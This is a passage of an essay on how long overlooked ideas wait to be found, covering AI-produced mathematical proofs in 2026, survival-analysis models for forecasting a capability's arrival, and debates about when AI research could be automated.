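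A belief of this kind can produce its own support, because it discourages people from trying to refute it. Like the investor considering an old, unused idea, a theorist should have learned little from 27 years without a refutation if few people were attempting one. If a theorist began with a 50 per cent probability that the hypothesis was false, and a false hypothesis had a 1 per cent chance of being refuted each year, that probability should have fallen only to 43 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance each year, it should have fallen to about 5.5 per cent. Matthias's rules for superconductors had the same weakness.

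Still, belief can't be the whole explanation. Refuting such a famous hypothesis would have made anyone's career, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried an approach very similar to the one that worked. Researchers also knew from the network of translations exactly which problem to attack, because a faster algorithm for it would lead to faster algorithms for many others.

The next result is consistent with belief having mattered. On 5 November Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refuted a related hypothesis about finding tightly connected groups, which earlier attempts had failed to refute. Chan and colleagues may have been encouraged by October's news or helped by the methods behind it, and the timing alone doesn't show which.

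The old belief was also not far wrong. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential. A weaker hypothesis from 1990, which rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99), remains plausible and can replace the old belief in many arguments.

AI models make it less risky to test a belief like this. A doctoral student who tries to refute something nearly every expert accepts risks years of work, while a company risks only the cost of running a model. Ginzburg advised testing every new material for superconductivity, and the low cost of each attempt makes it practical to test conjectures just as broadly.

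### A proof that needed a new part

In 2002, Subhash Khot proposed the *Unique Games Conjecture*, which concerns puzzles in which each point gets one of a fixed set of colours. Each rule links two points, and the colour of one determines the colour the other must have. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which some colouring satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles in which no colouring satisfies more than a tiny fraction. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for 3-SAT and thousands of other problems. If the conjecture is true, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is also NP-hard for many practical optimisation problems.

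OpenAI released an AI model's proof of the conjecture on 6 October, along with a version that a computer can check. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. This result is therefore much weaker evidence that people overlook ideas, because capable people were seriously looking for a proof and, by Moshkovitz's account, the construction they needed did not exist.

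The distinction is less sharp in mathematics than in engineering. A vacuum pump either exists or doesn't, but a new mathematical construction is an idea that somebody could in principle have had in 2002. It is more useful to ask how much a proof had to add to published work. The 3SUM algorithm adds a new use for an old identity, and the Unique Games proof apparently adds much more.

In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. If Moshkovitz is right, an AI model has already come up with one new technique, which makes that prediction seem less certain, though P versus NP may well be harder.

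### One problem in eleven

The Unique Games proof was part of a much larger release. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9 per cent. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) also puts the share at under 10 per cent, but thinks theoretical computer science might have advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades.

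The 9 per cent figure doesn't measure the share of open problems with overlooked answers, because some of the 372 proofs needed new constructions and some only made progress on a problem. Some of the problems the model failed to solve may still be within reach of a second attempt or a better model.

The 4,000 problems are also not a random sample of what mathematicians don't know, because someone had to choose each one and state it precisely enough to put in a prompt. The model can be expected to solve a smaller share of famous problems, which many capable people have already failed to solve, than of obscure ones, which one person may have worked on for a few afternoons. Without knowing how hard people had tried to solve each problem, nobody can tell whether the model was finding what experts had missed or doing work that no expert had got round to.

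Specialists could narrow this down by sampling fifty of the 372 at random, recording the newest earlier result each proof depends on, and counting the serious published attempts since that result appeared. A proof that uses only results from the 1980s, on a problem that dozens of people had attacked since, would be a case of an overlooked idea. This method would still miss ideas nobody had thought to ask for. The one-time pad would not have been on any list of open problems in 1880, because people who used ciphers didn't know they needed a better one.

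## Estimating when a capability with known ingredients will arrive

Forecasting is usually easier than it would have been for the one-time pad, because forecasters already have a capability in mind. They want to know how long it will take to arrive, given that its known ingredients exist. Arithmetic can show which assumptions matter most, though it can't supply the answer.

### A constant chance each year

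*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes a constant hazard rate as the simplest model in survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times. If the rate is h per year, the chance that a capability is still missing after t years is e^(−ht), and the median wait is about 0.69/h. At 2 per cent a year, the median is about 35 years.

Even a forecaster who knew this rate exactly couldn't name a useful date, because the capability has a 5 per cent chance of arriving within about two and a half years and a 5 per cent chance of taking more than 150. Under this model, the time already waited also doesn't change the odds, so after 35 years the median remaining wait is still 35 years.

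If search effort is the only limit on discovery, ten times the effort raises the rate to 20 per cent a year and cuts the median wait to 3.5 years. Often effort is only one of the limits. Ten teams that try the same things will find less than ten times as much as one team. If the rate grows only with the square root of effort, the median wait is still 11 years. And if every team needs a better battery, adding teams makes no difference until that battery exists.

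### When a long wait is evidence

A forecaster rarely knows whether a capability is *ready*, meaning that all its ingredients exist and are good enough. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) describes a similar setup in economists' standard models, where a research project is either good and may succeed with investment, or bad and never succeeds.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a capability has a 50 per cent chance of being ready, meaning that no part is missing. If it is ready, the hazard rate is 0.1 a year, and if a part is missing, the rate is zero. Twenty years then pass without success. The probability of this was e^(−2), or 13.5 per cent, if the capability was ready, and 100 per cent if a part was missing. The chance that it is ready therefore falls to (0.5 × 0.135)/(0.5 × 0.135 + 0.5 × 1), or 12 per cent.

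If AI-assisted search raises the hazard rate tenfold, to 1 a year, a ready capability has a 63 per cent chance of arriving within a year (1 − e^(−1)). Multiplying this by the 12 per cent chance that the capability is ready gives a 7.5 per cent chance of success in the next year, compared with 1.1 per cent at the old rate. Even faster search could not raise the chance of success above 12 per cent without a new ingredient. If the year passes without success, the chance that the capability is ready drops below 5 per cent.

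In general, if p is the starting probability that the capability is ready and T is the length of the wait,

P(ready) = p e^(−hT) / (p e^(−hT) + 1 − p).

Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Chance it is ready after the wait | Chance of success in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 7.5% |
| The wait was 50 years | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| The forecaster began 80% sure it was ready | 35% | 22% |
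| AI only doubles the rate | 12% | 2.2% |
| The old rate was 0.02, and AI raises it to 0.2 | 40% | 7.3% |
| Nobody was looking, and AI search has a rate of 1 | 50% | 32% |
| Missing parts have a 3% chance per year of arriving | 36% | 24% |

The old rate matters less than one might expect. If it was lower, the long wait is weaker evidence against success, but a tenfold increase also adds less to the chance of success. With even starting odds, a 20-year wait and a tenfold speed-up, the chance of success in the next year is at most about 11 per cent, whatever the old rate was.

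If nobody was looking, the wait provides no evidence, and the forecaster should keep the original odds. The old rate of discovery was zero, and multiplying it still gives zero, so the forecaster has to estimate directly how quickly a new search would succeed. AI could make the most difference in these cases, because it lets people search where nobody had thought it worth the effort.

The last row may be the most realistic. People keep improving batteries, chips and measuring instruments, so a capability that wasn't ready twenty years ago may be ready now. Even a 3 per cent yearly chance that the missing part arrives triples the probability that the capability is ready.

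When searchers are working through a list, a failure can make the next attempt more likely to succeed, even though it makes the search as a whole less likely to succeed. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) gives the example of a letter that has an 80 per cent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67 per cent, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10 to 17 per cent. After seven, both are 33 per cent. With a constant hazard rate that may be zero, both chances would have fallen.

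The 3,160 pairs of elements were a list of this kind. Each pair that failed to superconduct at a high temperature made it less likely that any pair would, but slightly more likely that the next one tested would. This holds only if people test each pair properly. Swift and White measured magnesium diboride's specific heat in 1957 but missed that it superconducts at a high temperature.

### Choosing a rate

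In practice the hazard rate is uncertain too. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, accounted for this uncertainty when forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He treated each year of research as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. In the simplest version of his method, if a forecaster would have given the first year a 1 in X chance of success, then after n failed years the chance for the next year is 1 in (X + n).

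When success seems unlikely to begin with, the starting estimate largely determines the revised one. For example, a visitor to a new country who expects a 1 in 2 chance of rain each day should lower that estimate to 1 in 12 after ten dry days, but a visitor who starts at 1 in 50 should lower it only to 1 in 60.

Davidson chose his starting estimate by looking at comparable projects. Eleven ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build took a median of 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved per year of research. He called all these comparisons weak, partly because the eleven technologies were all successes, and settled on a starting chance of about 1 in 300 per year for AGI. By 2020, the field had gone 64 years without achieving AGI since it began in 1956. That lowers the chance for the following year to 1 in 364 and makes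 the chance of AGI by 2036 about 4 per cent. Allowing for rapid growth in researchers and computing power raised his overall estimate to 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

The method deliberately ignores how close AI already seems to be, and progress since 2020 is a good reason to think its estimate is too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the method is mainly useful as an outside check on more detailed models, which may all share the same mistakes. Davidson's rule that a year without research doesn't count as a trial is useful for any technology. Under that rule, most of the years in the one-time pad's 37-year delay would hardly count as trials.

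For other capabilities, a forecaster should start with rates from the same field and period. The multiple inventions suggest a rate of about 10 per cent a year when several people are pursuing something important, and the one-time pad suggests a rate closer to 1 per cent when hardly anyone is working on the problem. Both rates are probably too high for inventions in general, because they come from things that somebody eventually made.

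Historical rates can go out of date quickly. At a rate of 1 in 170 a year, mathematicians would need about 16 years to resolve 9 per cent of a set of conjectures. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to, or progress on, about 9 per cent of 4,000 problems at once. The two sets of problems aren't strictly comparable, but the old rate is clearly too low for 2027. The new rate is hard to estimate, since the model presumably solved the easier problems first and the rest will go more slowly.

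### Parts, searchers and tests

Even when every part exists, each one has to perform well enough, and small doubts about each part add up. If a capability needs ten parts and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being good enough, the chance that all ten are is about 60 per cent.

Calculation can sometimes show that a technology is possible before anyone builds it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough to leave the Earth but that gunpowder could not. This was 41 years before a rocket first reached space, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI would like people to analyze specific future technologies in a similar way, by stating what AI can do and then estimating how long it would need to build each one. It acknowledges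 that it picked successful examples and that showing how a technology could work is easier than predicting when it will arrive.

How quickly someone combines known ingredients depends largely on how many people are searching. For the one-time pad, a forecaster would have needed to count codebreakers rather than everyone who used a code. If many capable people have wanted something for decades and worked on it, their failure strongly suggests that an ingredient is missing.

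How much AI can speed up a project depends on how long testing takes. A computer can check a formal proof automatically, but a drug trial takes years. If testing takes up 80 per cent of a project's time and AI makes only the remaining 20 per cent ten times as fast, the project goes only 1.2 times as fast. Assuming that AI makes search ten times as fast is therefore plausible for mathematics but optimistic for medicine.

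### Knowing what will come but not when

Gwern, who argued that Bitcoin's ingredients were old, thinks forecasters are often right about what will come and wrong about when. The main evidence in *Timing Technology* is a 1988 book by Stewart Brand about the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gwern found the book's predictions remarkably accurate, and many of them describe what became ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s. But few of the people in the book got rich from these ideas. Most were a few years too early or too late, and others succeeded instead.

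Virtual reality is a more extreme case, because people foresaw it in the 1950s, when computers and screens were far from good enough. Palmer Luckey, who sold his company Oculus to Facebook in 2014, said that somebody could have built its Rift headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, and in mid-2008 for about $500. He said the obstacle was that "nobody was paying attention", rather than anything technical. Jaron Lanier, who had tried to bring virtual reality to consumers decades earlier, blamed the cost of components such as sensors, displays and batteries.

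Both can be right, because they are talking about different periods. Lanier's generation lacked cheap parts, and the small, sharp screens headsets need became affordable only when manufacturers mass-produced them for smartphones. If Luckey's dates are correct, the Rift was technically feasible in 2007 and arrived about five years late rather than fifty. An engineer could check this by building a headset from parts sold in 2007.

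Experts may not be much help in judging whether the parts are good enough. Luckey remarked that virtual-reality researchers were unlikely to publish a paper concluding that they should not have a job for twenty years. In a 1969 poll, most AI researchers expected human-level AI in 10 to 100 years, a range that still looks reasonable. But respondents generally agreed that hardware was not the main obstacle, while Gwern estimates that the computers of the time were at least a million times too weak.

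Gwern thinks getting the timing exactly right is largely luck, because entrepreneurs keep trying an attractive idea and the one who happens to try just after it becomes feasible wins. A measurable trend, such as the falling cost of computing, can narrow the date to within a decade or so. Without one, Gwern suggests, investors could retry a promising failure at growing intervals, for example after 2.5 years, then 5, 10 and 20. On that schedule, the delay between an idea becoming feasible and the next attempt is never much longer than the time since somebody first tried it. Retrying more often would make sense where tests are cheap.

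Gwern's examples are all things that people already wanted and could picture as extensions of machines they had, such as a telephone with a screen or a computer small enough for a pocket. But nobody predicted the one-time pad in 1850 or the superconductivity of magnesium diboride in 1990. The longest delays tend to involve unpredicted ideas like these, so foresight about what will come is probably much poorer than the Media Lab suggests. Brand's book is better evidence than a list of remembered successes because he wrote it before anyone knew the outcome, but Gwern chose it afterwards and didn't count how many of its predictions were right or wrong.

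### Does full automation need new ideas?

AI researchers disagree about when AI will be able to do all human work, and much of the disagreement is about whether it still needs new ideas. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel changed his mind after seeing AI solve famous mathematical problems by persisting and by connecting ideas from different fields. He thinks the same abilities are useful in AI research, and gives the transformer as an example. Many researchers had identified its central mechanism, attention, before 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that the whole design could have been invented two years earlier.

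Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that today's models are still worse than people at almost everything and lack basic learning abilities. GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't edit his videos. He expects automated researchers to fill these gaps by making as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts that AI will become superhuman at the engineering and make experiments far easier, but doubts that this will make models dramatically different in nature. Good ideas would then become more valuable because they would be the scarce input.

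Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI has solved one of the Millennium Prize problems without that ability, and that AI companies care more about whether a method works than about theory. This is a good reply if an existing measure of progress would reveal the missing idea. Cindy Wu objects that defining a measure nobody can game is most of the work. Patel suggests several measures, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

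Text prediction is easy to score, but a small experiment can still fail to reveal a method whose advantage, like the transformer's, appears only at large scale. Finding such methods with Patel's measures would still require expensive runs.

The transformer's two-year delay also suggests that AI researchers don't leave important ideas unused for long. If so, the fast progress Patel describes would have to come mostly from finding new ideas quickly rather than using old ones. If full automation needs five more ideas as large as the transformer, one after another, and each would take people two years, the work would take them ten years. Researchers ten times as fast would finish in one. But if half of each two years goes on training runs that can't be hurried, the faster researchers would need five and a half years. The evaluation organisation METR, which Patel cites, found that Anthropic's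 progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier and credited most of the increase to AI. That is a large effect, but far smaller than the tenfold speedup in this example.

Limits on computing power and data are central to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They disagree mainly about a *software-only singularity*, in which AIs improve AI research by using a fixed supply of computing power and roughly fixed data ever more efficiently. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this process to run very far, and gives it a 10 to 20 per cent chance in the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent, and thinks current weaknesses, such as the need for so much data, will disappear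 soon after AI takes over the research.

Erdil's two answers make sense together if he is unsure whether today's approach is ready. According to Patel's summary, he gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, or about 11 per cent a year. At that rate, the median date would be around 2033. His median of 2040 for full automation requires the rate to fall to about 4 per cent a year after 2029, as it could if a lack of success by then made him doubt today's approach more. The comparison is rough, because full automation also includes physical work and could come later for that reason alone.

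Kokotajlo and Erdil might agree about how fast the search would succeed once the ingredients are in place, and disagree only about whether they are in place now. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 a year if today's methods and computing power are enough, and zero otherwise. Under this model, which neither of them uses, Kokotajlo's 50 per cent by 2029 corresponds to a 57 per cent chance that they are enough, and Erdil's 20 per cent to a 23 per cent chance.

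The arrival date is easier to predict when many small ideas are missing than when one large idea is. If one large idea is missing and the average wait for it is 20 years, the middle 90 per cent of outcomes run from about 1 year to 60. If a hundred small ideas must be found one after another and the average total is also 20 years, that range narrows to about 17 to 23, because fast and slow discoveries average out. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for AI that improves AI. In its main example, which is an illustration and not a forecast, the intelligence explosion comes after almost 17 months if progress consists of many tiny ideas. If progress depends on a few large ideas, there is a 14 to 20 per cent chance that the explosion comes within a year, but it may also come much later.

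Forecasts should start to agree as the date gets closer if Patel is right that AI research is mostly a long series of measurable improvements. But if Lambert is right that a few good ideas matter most, forecasters could agree on every rate and still miss the date by decades.

On the simple model above, if there is no intelligence explosion by 2029, Kokotajlo's confidence that the methods and computing power of 2026 were enough for one should fall from 57 to about 14 per cent, and Erdil's from 23 to about 4 per cent. Their confidence in the methods and computing power of 2029 should fall less, since companies will have added to both by then. If governments or companies slow AI research in the meantime, the absence of an explosion will be weaker evidence, for the same reason that Davidson doesn't count a year without research.
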